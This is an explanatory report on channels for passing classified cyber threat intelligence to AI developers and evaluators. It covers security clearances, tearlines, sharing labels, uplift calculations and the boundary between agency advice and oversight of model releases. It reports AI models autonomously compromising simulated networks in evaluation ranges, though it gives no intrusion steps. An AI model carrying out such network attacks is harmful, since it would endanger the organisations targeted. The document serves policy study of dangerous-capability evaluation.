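# Channels for passing classified cyber threat knowledge to AI developers and civilian evaluators

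## What security agencies know about hacking, and where an AI cyber assessment could use it

Intelligence and security agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in Britain, watch foreign hacking groups, investigate break-ins to computer networks and in some cases run intrusions of their own. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models now need some of the same knowledge, because their models can hack. So do the civilian evaluators that test those models from outside the security agencies, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain. In December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber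 range* (2026).

An AI cyber assessment tests how far a model can carry out or assist hacking, and includes the judgement drawn from the test. Security agencies' knowledge might make these assessments more accurate, but much of it is secret, and an agency that supplies secret evidence may also gain influence over which models companies release. The practical problem is to share the knowledge without giving agencies that influence.

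### How classification works

US presidents set almost all of the country's rules on official secrets. The main exception is nuclear weapons information, which is governed by an act of Congress, according to Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). The rules are in the Information Security Oversight Office's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). An authorised official may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced, and only if it falls into one of eight categories. The official must also expect, on reasonable grounds, that its release would damage national security, and must be able to describe the damage. The information is classified as Confidential if the official expects damage, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave.

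Two of the eight categories bear directly on hacking. One covers the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems that matter to national security, and the other covers intelligence sources and methods, meaning how an agency learned something. Agencies keep some findings secret to protect sources and methods, even when the findings would hardly surprise an expert. It may be common knowledge that a certain hacking group works fast, but the group could infer from a report with exact timings that someone had watched it, and perhaps from where.

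Agencies can respond with a sanitised report, a version of the finding that does not reveal sources and methods. Under the executive order, officials should, whenever practicable, put the secret part in an addendum or prepare a version at the lowest possible classification level. If they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy, they should not classify the information at all.

Other provisions of the order make it harder to build tests. Anyone who summarises or extracts classified material must carry its markings into the new document, so a hacking exercise derived from a secret report may well be secret too. Officials may also classify a compilation of public items if the combination reveals something that meets the standard for classification, so a test suite could become secret even if every exercise in it came from open material. If an official cannot name an earlier release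 date, the material stays classified for ten years by default, and usually for no more than 25. By comparison, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task a model can manage was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

It is hard to judge from outside how much of this secrecy is necessary. Harper, who argues for reform, calls most classification decisions subjective. In 2017, the last year with government-wide counts, officials made 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, over 800 for each original. The order invites authorised holders of information, including those outside the classifying agency, to challenge a classification they think improper, but an evaluator who has never seen the finding cannot do so.

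To see classified information, a person needs a security clearance, a government decision that they may receive such information up to a stated level. A company needs the equivalent decision, a facility clearance, before it can hold classified material or sponsor its staff for clearances. According to the IT Law Wiki, a cleared person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know, which means they see only what their task requires. Whoever holds the information must confirm the other person's identity, clearance and need to know, according to a US government briefing booklet in the archive of The Black Vault. This works well enough inside an agency, where the holder understands the other person's job. But an intelligence analyst may have no idea which tests an AI company runs, and so be unable to tell that a particular finding would change one of them.

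### Five kinds of agency knowledge

Security agencies know five kinds of things about hacking that a tester could use: what adversaries want, what tradecraft they use, how long their intrusions take, which vulnerabilities nobody has disclosed, and how well real targets are defended.

Knowledge of adversaries' intentions covers which groups are active, whom they target and what they would do with a better tool. Agencies already publish some of this as conclusions without the supporting evidence. In November 2026 the NCSC judged it highly likely that, within two years, AI would help hostile actors extort victims with ransomware, trick people and exploit software flaws more efficiently and on a larger scale, according to Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment*. Knowing the conclusion and the agency's confidence in it is useful for planning but little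 help in designing a test.

Tradecraft means the methods a hacking or intelligence service uses, including how it gains access, moves, hides and chooses targets. Security agencies have no monopoly on this knowledge. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, draws on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's threat analysts, and on the breach records of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Few governments can see more of ordinary cybercrime. The public record is less detailed on the most capable attackers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation SaferAI, sets out nine attack scenarios, with attackers graded on a five-point scale from hobbyists to the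 most capable states. It describes attacks by the two highest grades only in broad phases, because their methods are "often unknown or highly varied".

Information about how long an intrusion takes is even scarcer. Investigators called in after a break-in can reconstruct part of the timeline, but they rarely learn how many weeks the attackers spent preparing. An agency that can observe the group itself could measure how long the work took.

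Undisclosed vulnerabilities are software flaws that the maker does not know about or that nobody has made public. Governments look for them. In Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead"*, Chichester, an NCSC official speaking about frontier AI models, said that government was finding vulnerabilities "that would have taken weeks or months to find". The remark does not show how many flaws any government keeps secret. An agency that relies on such a flaw for its own operations has a reason to keep it out of any test.

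Finally, agencies see how well real organisations protect themselves. A company seldom knows any defences but its own, whereas the NCSC advises and assists organisations across a whole country. In the US, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 made the NSA's director head of the committee that oversees the security of the government's classified systems (Hernandez, 2026, *Trump signs new order establishing cyberscruity principles for US national security systems*). This puts knowledge of how attackers work and how well the most sensitive targets are defended in one agency.

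### The steps of an assessment

An assessment starts with a threat model, a statement of who attacks whom, how and why. Murray and colleagues combine a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack, then discard the unrealistic combinations. Rodriguez and colleagues chose attack patterns by how common they are, how much harm they do and how likely AI is to help. Both methods depend on recorded incidents, which leave out attacks that nobody noticed. Ransomware victims learn of the attack when they receive the ransom demand, but a good espionage operation may never be detected. Assessors could therefore use agencies' knowledge of adversaries' intentions and tradecraft to add a scenario that outsiders have missed, or to remove one that no adversary is pursuing.

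The next step is choosing tasks, and open expertise serves it well. Rodriguez and colleagues look for bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, money or skill, and aim their tests there. AISI began with public hacking puzzles but moved to purpose-built simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, because the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic and represented defensive monitoring poorly (Ghanem, 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*). Private firms can do much of the building. SpecterOps' sales page, *Cyber Ranges for AI*, includes thanks from AISI for designing and building ranges "foundational" to the institute's research.

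Evaluators have found ways to test models on problems whose answers weren't in their training data, without using an agency's stock of undisclosed vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) reports that Irregular, a private AI security lab, has models attack real products with no planted flaws and no hints. Zero Energy, the AISI network that the OpenAI models took over, had no planted route either. An agency could still use its secret stock afterwards to check whether a flaw the model found was new to the agency too. Its knowledge of tradecraft and real defences is more useful at this step of the assessment, because it helps evaluators judge whether the exercise resembles anything an attacker would meet. The NCSC gave this kind of help when it reviewed Zero Energy's security design. A reviewer can say that a network looks unrealistic without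 revealing how they know.

Scoring involves measuring how far the model got and comparing its performance with people's. The first is a technical task that outsiders handle competently. Irregular, for example, estimates each challenge's difficulty before the run, gives credit for partial progress, and uses automated checks and human experts to grade the result. For the second, The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* cites AISI's estimate that human experts would need about 20 hours for a 32-step attack on one of its ranges. An Anthropic model completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Evaluators use such comparisons to derive uplift, which is how much better, faster or cheaper an attacker does with the AI than without it.

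Uplift depends on the baseline, the attacker's performance without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the companion to the SaferAI study, uses that baseline as the reference point for the rest of its analysis. Murray and colleagues built theirs from press reports, government and police publications, security vendors' data and case studies, and had an outside expert review each model. When nine specialists then estimated the effect of AI on one scenario, they disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and of attempts per year, than about the chance that a given step succeeds. Some of that difference is expected, since a probability cannot exceed one and a count has no such limit. Still, intelligence agencies count attackers and track when they act, so these are the estimates their knowledge could most directly change.

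A threshold is the assessment result above which a developer acts, for example by adding safeguards or holding back a release. Murray and colleagues object that the usual thresholds measure what a model can do and leave out the harm that would follow. Agencies' knowledge of how well targets are defended could help estimate that harm, because a given skill is more dangerous where defences are poor. But intelligence services have no special knowledge about how much danger to accept.

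The last step is to judge what the result means outside the laboratory. AISI has said its ranges lack active defenders and defensive tools, so it drew only a narrow conclusion about Anthropic's Mythos Preview, that the model could attack at least "small, weakly defended" systems once someone had access to the network. Zero Energy had stronger protection, including automated defences, but no human responders. It was also small, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly encounters. He also observed, according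 to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, that the simulated network may be better secured than many live ones. Knowledge of real defences made the same score more worrying, and Haigh was able to say so publicly.

Knowing how hackers work is not enough to predict what AI models can do. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months on the test, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts.

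### The example finding

A single classified fact can change an assessment. In a hypothetical case, public sources estimate that a skilled team needs 20 days for one stage of an intrusion, and a new AI model cuts that to 4. A classified report then reveals that one state group already completes the stage in 4 days without the model.

| Attacker | Days without AI | Days with AI | Uplift in speed |
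|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled team, public estimate | 20 | 4 | 20 ÷ 4 = 5 |
| State group, classified report | 4 | 4 | 4 ÷ 4 = 1, no gain |

The report changes only the baseline for one attacker, and the model's performance stays the same. An evaluator concerned about espionage by that state can worry less about this stage. For other attackers the fivefold uplift stands, and it looks more worrying than before, because 4 days turns out to be a state service's pace and the AI lets an ordinary skilled team match it.

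The "no gain" result assumes that nobody using the model can finish in under 4 days. If the state group combined the AI with its own methods and finished in 2 days, its uplift would be twofold, and a report on its unaided work cannot rule that out. The result also measures only speed. Murray and colleagues separate the chance of success, the number of attacks and the ability to reach better-defended targets, and a group that is already fast might use AI to run more operations at once. The figures also cover only one stage of an intrusion. If the other stages take 40 days that the AI does not shorten, the skilled team's total falls from 60 days to 44, a gain of about 1.4 times rather than 5.

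The figure of 4 days, the name of the group, and how the agency found out could each be secret in the report. A sanitised version might read "at least one well-resourced group completes this stage in about four days without AI". That sentence is enough for all the arithmetic in the table. However, the evaluator would have to take it on trust, and the group might recognise itself if very few groups can work that fast.

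### Advice and oversight

Oversight is the power to set thresholds, designate models, impose conditions or delay release. Advice is information or opinion that the recipient may reject. An agency that passes on the 4-day figure and leaves a civilian evaluator to decide what to do about the model is giving advice. Whatever the arrangement is called, the agency is exercising oversight if its decision that the model has crossed a threshold obliges a developer to act differently.

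Secrecy blurs the boundary, because a recipient who cannot examine the evidence for a claim cannot easily reject it. A formal role can blur it too. The House Republican Policy Committee's summary (2026) of Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 US order that set up a classified cyber benchmark, describes a voluntary framework with no mandatory licensing. Yet the NSA's director sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Mingyan Liu objects in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that no outsider is in a position to catch an error.

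Channels differ in what they pass on, in what form, who may use it, and who decides. For the example finding, an agency might pass on the figure alone, or include the group's name and the supporting evidence. It might share this as a full report, a spoken briefing, a sanitised sentence or a test it has already adjusted. The people allowed to use it might be one cleared engineer, a whole evaluation team or the general public. Different people may decide whether the finding leaves the agency and what it means for the model.

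## Cleared staff at AI companies

An agency can pass classified threat information to an AI developer by telling an employee who holds a security clearance. The information stays classified and reaches someone who understands the developer's tests. But the employee is not allowed to share it with most of her colleagues, and the government decides whether she keeps her access.

### How a company and its staff obtain clearances

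US companies handle classified material under the National Industrial Security Program, a set of federal rules on who may see it and how to protect it. A company cannot apply for its own facility clearance and must be sponsored by a government agency or an already cleared contractor, according to the federal regulation *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* (eCFR). The company must also need the information to meet a legitimate requirement of the US or a foreign government. An AI developer that only wants better tests for its own model does not obviously qualify, so it would probably need a contract or testing agreement that involves classified information.

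The company must be organised under US law, be located in the US and have a record of lawful conduct. A senior manager, a security officer and an official responsible for insider threats must all hold clearances, and the last two must be US citizens.

Under the foreign ownership rules in the eCFR, the government also considers whether a foreign interest could direct the company's management in a way that exposes secrets or disrupts classified work. That power might come from shares, a contract or a say in choosing the board. An AI developer that gave a foreign state's investment fund a large stake and a board seat might have to restrict the fund's rights before it could get a clearance. If the fund invested after the company was cleared and the company refused to negotiate protections, the government would invalidate the clearance.

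A company with a facility clearance needs separate government approval to store secret documents. Without it, staff have to read the documents somewhere else, such as at an agency. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which includes much intelligence reporting, has stricter access controls and usually requires a specially built secure room.

An agency can also request a limited clearance for a company, covering a single contract, agreement or circumstance. The agency must explain the compelling need and formally accept the risk, and the clearance extends only to that agency's information. This might suit an agency that wants to tell one developer about one finding.

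Once the company is eligible, it may request clearances for employees who need access for classified work. It must keep the number to a minimum, and the rules forbid requests meant to build a "cache of cleared employees". An AI developer therefore could not clear its whole test team in case a useful briefing was offered later.

Each applicant completes a questionnaire and gives fingerprints. Investigators check records and, where necessary, interview people who know the applicant. Government adjudicators then decide whether access is clearly consistent with national security.

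The duties in the standard nondisclosure agreement, Standard Form 312, last for life unless the government releases the signer in writing. People with access to SCI also agree in writing to submit anything they write that might draw on it for government review before showing it to anyone without clearance. A test lead who later joined a university might have to send the government her paper on evaluating AI systems' hacking abilities before publishing it.

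### Homeland Security's programme for private firms

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs a separate programme for clearing people in private firms. A 2014 law, reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires DHS to let several groups apply for clearances, including owners and operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security may add anyone else they consider appropriate, which could include staff at AI developers. A regulation on FindLaw also lets the Secretary decide who is eligible for a clearance and manage the sharing of classified information for cybersecurity.

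The department chooses the candidates. In an older privacy assessment of the programme, DHS describes employees called nominators, who identify and approach people in industry. The criteria include being a leader of an industry sector, or an infrastructure owner, operator or senior official with the authority to make changes. They favour executives who can act on a warning. An AI company's head of security might qualify where the engineer who writes its tests would not. The head of security would then know the 4-day figure but be unable to tell the engineer.

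### How long a clearance takes

The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees reform of personnel vetting, publishes official government-wide clearance times in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). These run from the first request for the applicant's information to the recorded decision, and until recently they excluded the slowest tenth of cases. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reports separate figures for private-sector applicants, which average all cases. Those figures come from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most background investigations.

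| Measure | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Whole government, fastest 90% of cases, January to March 2026 | 85 days | 148 days |
| Government target | 40 days | 75 days |
| Private-sector applicants, all cases, 2026 | 197 days | 243 days |

In the government-wide rows, "Secret" covers all moderate-risk positions and "Top Secret" covers all high-risk ones. An AI company should expect wait times closer to those in the bottom row. For a private-sector Top Secret applicant, adjudication takes longer than the investigation, at 126 days compared with 97.

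The government-wide vetting time for high-risk positions fell from 220 days to 148 in the two quarters to March 2026. Before that, initial Top Secret clearances had taken longer and longer for several years, according to the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The underlying data may be poor. *What DCSA Actually Does*, a guide on a job-board blog, reports that a December 2025 GAO review found 86% of agencies' vetting timeliness data inaccurate.

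The company also needs its own clearance. DCSA aims to finish vetting 90% of companies, including their foreign ownership, within 14 days of receiving the paperwork. However, it publishes no actual processing times and returns 67% of submissions as incomplete, according to Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a post on the same job-board blog.

*Building AI Surge Capacity*, a report from the Institute for Law & AI, examines how the government could bring in outside AI experts during a crisis. It found that a Secret clearance typically takes several months, and that Top Secret with SCI takes at least six months and often a year or more. People who move between agencies may wait weeks or months for the new one to accept their clearance. Agencies also judge past drug use inconsistently, with some tolerating almost none and others overlooking use from several years ago. This inconsistency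 matters because many of the candidates work in Silicon Valley.

An interim clearance can save several months. The government may grant temporary access for up to a year while the investigation continues. Only US citizens are eligible, and LawAI's interviewees warned that some agencies restrict interim holders so heavily that the clearance is of little use. About 80% of people going through vetting start work after a preliminary decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). That figure includes many jobs that involve no secrets, so it is a poor guide to how soon a tester could see a classified report.

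These delays are long compared with the pace of AI progress. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated, it more than triples in the eight months that a private-sector employee waits for a Top Secret clearance. A company that applies for clearances only after it notices a worrying model will probably have replaced that model before its staff are cleared to discuss it with an agency.

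LawAI suggests clearing outside experts in advance and keeping them on standby while they keep their normal jobs. A developer could not do this alone because companies are banned from building up a reserve of cleared staff. An agency might be able to do it by contracting for standby work, which would give the company a reason to request the clearances.

### What AI companies have asked for

In a March 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic (2025) asked for faster security clearances for people in industry. It also proposed classified and unclassified channels for American AI developers and the intelligence agencies to share ordinary cyber threat intelligence and reports of malicious use of AI models with each other.

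Anthropic listed these requests under improving security at AI laboratories, where its main argument was the risk that foreign states would steal models. For testing, it proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian body, develop national security evaluations in consultation with the intelligence agencies and in partnership with developers. It also asked for a government team with expertise in both AI and national security, and for classified computing on which to run the tests. Under this plan, cleared company staff would mostly use classified information to defend the company, and government evaluators would use it to design tests. The submission doesn't rule out a company using what it learned from the channels in its own tests.

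The request doesn't state how many of Anthropic's staff already held clearances. LawAI counts hundreds of researchers working on alignment, safety and security at companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but doesn't separate those with clearances from those without. A company may not use its facility clearance for advertising or promotion, though it may advertise jobs that require a personal clearance. Job advertisements are therefore more likely than company announcements to provide evidence of cleared staff, but they don't show how many cleared people a company already employs.

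### What a cleared test lead can do with the finding

Suppose a test lead at an AI company has a Top Secret clearance. In an agency's secure room, she learns the example finding, that the state group takes 4 days without AI. Her team knows only the public estimate of 20 days and has used it to calculate a fivefold uplift for its new model.

The cleared employee may discuss the finding with anyone who has the right clearance and a need to know, in a place approved for the purpose. She may not type it into the company's ordinary systems, including its own AI model. Whether she can change a test outside the secure room depends mainly on whether the change would reveal the secret to an uncleared person. A spreadsheet or test settings derived from the report could be classified too. The rules leave room for judgement, but the likely answers follow.

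| Change to the unclassified test | May she make it? | May she explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the 20-day baseline with 4 days | No, because the number is secret | No |
| Report no uplift for state groups | No, because anyone who knows the model took 4 days could work out the baseline | No |
| Calculate uplift for every baseline from 2 to 40 days | Probably, if public evidence is enough to justify it | Yes, by pointing to the uncertainty in public estimates |
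| Move staff from this stage to another | Unclear, because colleagues might guess why | Only if there is a genuine public reason |
| Ask the agency for a version she can share | Yes, in a secure setting | Yes, if the agency agrees to release it |

If a cleared employee is unsure whether information is classified, the standard agreement requires her to check with an authorised official before disclosing it. This applies even if she thinks the information is harmless or that colleagues could have guessed it.

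The third row is the safest of the changes she could make without the agency's help. A model that takes 4 days gives a tenfold uplift against a baseline of 40 days, fivefold against 20 and none against 4. If the team commits in writing, before she attends the briefing, to reporting the whole range, what she learns there does not change the test. But the team then gets little benefit from the briefing, because she knows which end of the range is right for one important attacker and cannot say so.

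This becomes a problem when the company has to make a decision. Suppose it has promised extra safeguards if a model gives state groups more than a twofold uplift. The uncleared team will recommend the safeguards, but the test lead will know they are unnecessary for this group and this stage. If she keeps quiet, the company wastes some money and effort.

Suppose instead that the secret report put the group's unaided time at 60 days. The true uplift would be 60 ÷ 4 = 15, three times what the team believed, and if she said nothing, the company might release a dangerous model. She would have strong grounds to ask for more tests, and she could probably do so without revealing the reason, because testers often ask for more tests. Colleagues would find it much harder to accept an unexplained request to drop a safeguard. A company could reasonably make it a rule that cleared staff can ask for more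 caution without giving reasons but have to justify less caution with evidence that others can examine.

The company could also get a clearance for the executive who makes the decision. The executive and the cleared employee could then discuss the evidence in a secure room. But the written reasons for the decision would remain classified, so the rest of the company and any uncleared outside evaluator could not check them.

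### Foreign colleagues and the 2026 dispute

Uncleared American staff at an AI company can in principle apply for clearances if their work on a government contract requires it, but their foreign colleagues mostly cannot. In rare cases the US government grants a limited access authorisation to a non-citizen who has unusual and urgently needed skills when no suitable American is readily available. This authorisation does not cover Top Secret material or intelligence information, so it would almost certainly not cover a report on a foreign hacking group, even for an engineer from a close ally.

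The citizenship requirement for clearances affects many people in the industry. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the US in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Some of them will have since become citizens, and figures for individual companies are not public, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of a given test team is ineligible.

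Foreign staff may also be unable to see some unclassified material. Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the US counts as exporting it to that person's country. Permanent residents are exempt, though they still cannot get a clearance. Just Security warns that a model might reveal controlled information to whoever runs a pre-release cyber evaluation. A foreign tester might then need an export licence to see the results, even if the test contained no government secrets.

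On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to two of Anthropic's AI models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, requiring the company to have a licence to give any foreign person, anywhere, access to them. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees' access. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation, but the settlement covered only those two models.

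According to Just Security, the technology news outlet The Information reported that officials had proposed going further and barring foreign employees of US laboratories from frontier models altogether, but that industry opposition kept the idea out of the June executive order. A week before the letter to Anthropic, a presidential memorandum had offered AI companies help with vetting their personnel, which suggested that the government expected foreign staff to stay.

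Just Security argues for vetting in proportion to access. Most employees would need only basic checks, people who run cyber evaluations would face questions about foreign contacts, and those able to copy a model or disable its safeguards would face the closest scrutiny. Defence and semiconductor firms have long used similar plans. The case is strong where export rules are the obstacle, because those rules allow licences and, for some countries, exceptions. But passing the vetting would not get a foreign engineer into a classified briefing.

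California law gives applicants rights to see certain background reports about them, which makes it hard for companies to run confidential checks on foreign influence. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about access. The drawback is that the company would decide who may run its cyber tests without seeing the reasons for the recommendation.

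### Two-tier teams, insider risk and dependence on the agency

Clearances create two classes of employee, even when everyone on a team is American. Cleared staff can override a discussion by hinting at something they know, and their colleagues cannot tell whether the hint is well founded. Companies can limit this effect by keeping the cleared group small and out of routine scoring. The uncleared team can build and run the tests, while one or two cleared people check whether the scenario is realistic.

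Clearing employees also adds an insider risk, because someone who leaks could expose government secrets as well as the company's. But the government has investigated that person and keeps checking their records automatically, which is more scrutiny than most employers can manage. ClearanceJobs reports that about 984,000 people in industry are enrolled in these continuous checks. Industry representatives complained at a meeting with DCSA that they have no reliable timeline for resolving the alerts these checks raise, and that an unresolved alert can stop a cleared employee from moving to new work.

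The objection most relevant to oversight is that the government can withdraw clearances. If it suspends or revokes an employee's eligibility, the company must cut off her access immediately. An employee who loses a temporary clearance cannot appeal. A company with large classified contracts might hesitate to criticise an agency it depends on, even if the agency never threatens it.

There are some protections. Adjudicators follow published government-wide guidelines on an individual's reliability, and the agency that clears an employee may not be the one that briefs her. Losing a clearance cuts off the company's access to classified evidence, but the company can still test and release models, and tests based on public evidence can continue as before.

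The briefing agency can influence the company without changing anyone's clearance. If the company lets a cleared test lead delay a release without giving reasons, the agency could cause a delay by choosing what to tell the lead. To reduce this influence, the company could let an unexplained objection trigger further tests with a deadline, but not block the release. The agency would then have to release some evidence that the whole team could examine, or let the company decide without it.

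## One-way briefings, sanitised reports and classified signatures

An agency can pass on some of what it knows without giving anyone at an AI company lasting access to secrets. It can brief executives for a day, issue a sanitised report, or give technical signatures to an internet provider that uses them on the company's behalf. The agency chooses what to release, and the company can still decide what to do about its models. But the company learns less than a cleared employee would and has few ways to check what it is told.

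### Classified briefings and one-day access

Agencies sometimes give people a security clearance for a single meeting. In April 2013 the FBI gave scores of American bank executives temporary clearances so that they could join a classified video conference from its field offices, Richard McFeely, then a senior FBI official, told Reuters a month later. Attackers had been disrupting the banks' websites for most of a year, and the FBI wanted to tell the executives who was behind the attacks.

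Temporary access for a briefing spares executives the months-long wait for an ordinary clearance. The access ends with the meeting, but the duty to keep the secret lasts for life. Any notes they took would be as secret as the briefing and would have to stay in a secure room, so they leave with only what they remember and may repeat only what the agency has approved.

Listeners can usually ask questions, though the briefer can answer only as far as the agency has authorised for that audience. In the example finding, asking what the times include could change the result. The state group and the AI model each take 4 days, which suggests no uplift. Suppose the model's 4 days include preparation, such as mapping the target's network, but the agency started timing the group only when its attack began. If the group's preparation takes another 6 days, its real baseline is 10 days and the uplift is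 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5. A company that had promised extra safeguards above a twofold uplift would then have to apply them.

An executive at a one-day classified briefing may not know the tests well enough to ask the right questions. Her test team could write the questions beforehand, since they contain nothing secret, but she could not share the answers with them. The briefing can therefore correct a threshold decision only if she makes the decision herself, and her colleagues would have to take it on trust. It cannot inform the design of a test task unless the agency gives her wording she may repeat to the people who build the tests.

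### Tearlines

American intelligence agencies call such a sentence a tearline, because the releasable part of a printed report sat below a line so that the reader could tear it off and pass it on. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, set out the rules in Intelligence Community Directive 209, *Tearline Production and Dissemination*. It issued the directive in September 2012, following a 2004 law on intelligence reform (Federation of American Scientists, 2012). The directive was still on the office's *Intelligence Community Directives* list in April 2026.

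A tearline gives the substance of a secret report without revealing sources, methods or operational details. Agencies must keep its facts and judgments consistent with the original and write it for the broadest readership they can reach while protecting their sources. Some reports carry a marking that lets the originating agency control all further distribution. If such a report contains threat information, the agency must normally issue a tearline with it. Exceptions include the President's daily brief and finished analyses that draw on every type of source.

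A tearline may still be secret, because agencies have to lower the classification only "when possible", and some tearlines merely relax the rules on which cleared people may read them. The main exception is for raw, unevaluated threat reports that name a specific American target, place or method of attack. Agencies must send those out with an unclassified tearline that describes the source as "potentially credible" or its credibility as "undetermined".

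Agencies may also omit eight categories of information from tearlines, including counterintelligence, covert action, information from sensitive foreign partners, and the sensitive compartmented information (SCI) found in much intelligence reporting. An agency could therefore probably withhold the example finding without breaking the rules.

If a report has no tearline, or its tearline leaves out something useful, a recipient may request a new one. The agency generally has seven days to answer a routine request and 24 hours to answer an urgent one, which must concern an imminent threat to Americans or to the country. A request about a wrong baseline in an AI company's tests would be routine, but seven days is still far quicker than getting someone a security clearance.

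The requester must state the intended use and readers, and may propose wording, but the originating agency has to approve it. If the agency refuses, it must give a reason. The requester can appeal to the head of that agency, and the head of an intelligence agency can take an unresolved dispute to the Director of National Intelligence.

These procedures are mostly designed for use between intelligence agencies. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and AI companies are outside government, so either would probably need an intelligence agency to make the request for them and to dispute a refusal. They would also have to know that the report existed, and a cleared test lead could help with that.

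The tearline's usefulness depends on its wording. The table shows four ways an agency might describe the state group's unaided speed. In each case the AI model takes 4 days, and the company has promised extra safeguards if the uplift for this group is more than twofold.

| Tearline wording | Baseline | Uplift | Does it settle the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "About four days" | 4 days | 4 ÷ 4 = 1 | Yes, below |
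| "Less than a week" | Under 7 days | Under 7 ÷ 4 = 1.75 | Yes, below |
| "Less than two weeks" | Under 14 days | Under 14 ÷ 4 = 3.5 | No |
| "Faster than the public estimate" | Under 20 days | Under 20 ÷ 4 = 5 | No |

The threshold falls at a baseline of 8 days, so the company only needs to know whether the group's figure is above or below 8. "Less than a week" is as useful to the company as the exact figure and makes it harder for the group to recognise itself. The company is therefore more likely to get an answer if it asks "is it more or less than eight days?" than if it asks for the number. But the question also shows the agency which answer would trigger the safeguards, and an agency that cared about the outcome could choose its wording accordingly. The requirement to stay consistent with the original report limits this, but the company cannot see the original to check.

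The finding may also turn out to be wrong. The directive gives some protection by requiring agencies to tell tearline recipients in good time if they change their view of a source's credibility. An evaluator who has used the 4-day figure should record which results depend on it, so that the team can recalculate them.

A bare number does not describe how the group works, so testers cannot base a task on it, but they could base one on a tearline about tradecraft. If the agency wrote that the group relies on stolen administrator passwords and rarely uses malicious software, the testers could plant such passwords in a simulated network and see whether the model finds and uses them. Tradecraft may be harder to release, though, because a group that learns an agency has noticed one of its habits can drop it.

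### Sharing labels and a public advisory

A tearline determines what the recipient learns, while a separate convention, the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), governs how far the recipient may share it. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the protocol, and security agencies in many countries use it for unclassified information. The source chooses one of the labels below, and a recipient who wants to share more widely has to ask the source. The last column applies the labels to an unclassified version of the 4-day figure.

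| Label | Who may receive the information | What an AI company could do with the figure |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals the source tells | The test lead knows it but cannot pass it on |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | The whole test team can recalculate uplift |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and the organisation's clients who need it | The company can also warn customers |
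| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public | Other developers, and probably civilian evaluators, can check the calculation |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | The company can print it in a published safety report |

The labels have no legal force of their own, but a company that ignores one can expect to receive less information in future. The difference between AMBER and GREEN matters most for an AI cyber assessment, because an outside evaluator is not normally the company's client. Under AMBER, the company could lower its estimate of uplift but could not show the evaluator why unless the source agreed.

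Joint public advisories carry the widest sharing label. One of the best known concerns Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that broke into American infrastructure. Microsoft dated the group's activity to mid-2021. The New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies and Microsoft detected its code in telecommunications systems in Guam and elsewhere around February 2023. Agencies from the US, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published an advisory on 24 May 2023, the same day Microsoft released its own account. That was roughly three months after the reported detection and nearly two years after the start date Microsoft gave. A second advisory in February 2024 added that the hackers had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years.

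Three months is fast for declassification. It probably helped that Microsoft had found part of the evidence itself, so the agencies had fewer secrets to protect. They also had a pressing reason to publish, because the victims could not remove intruders they did not know about. An agency that holds a finding about how quickly a group works has no comparable reason to hurry.

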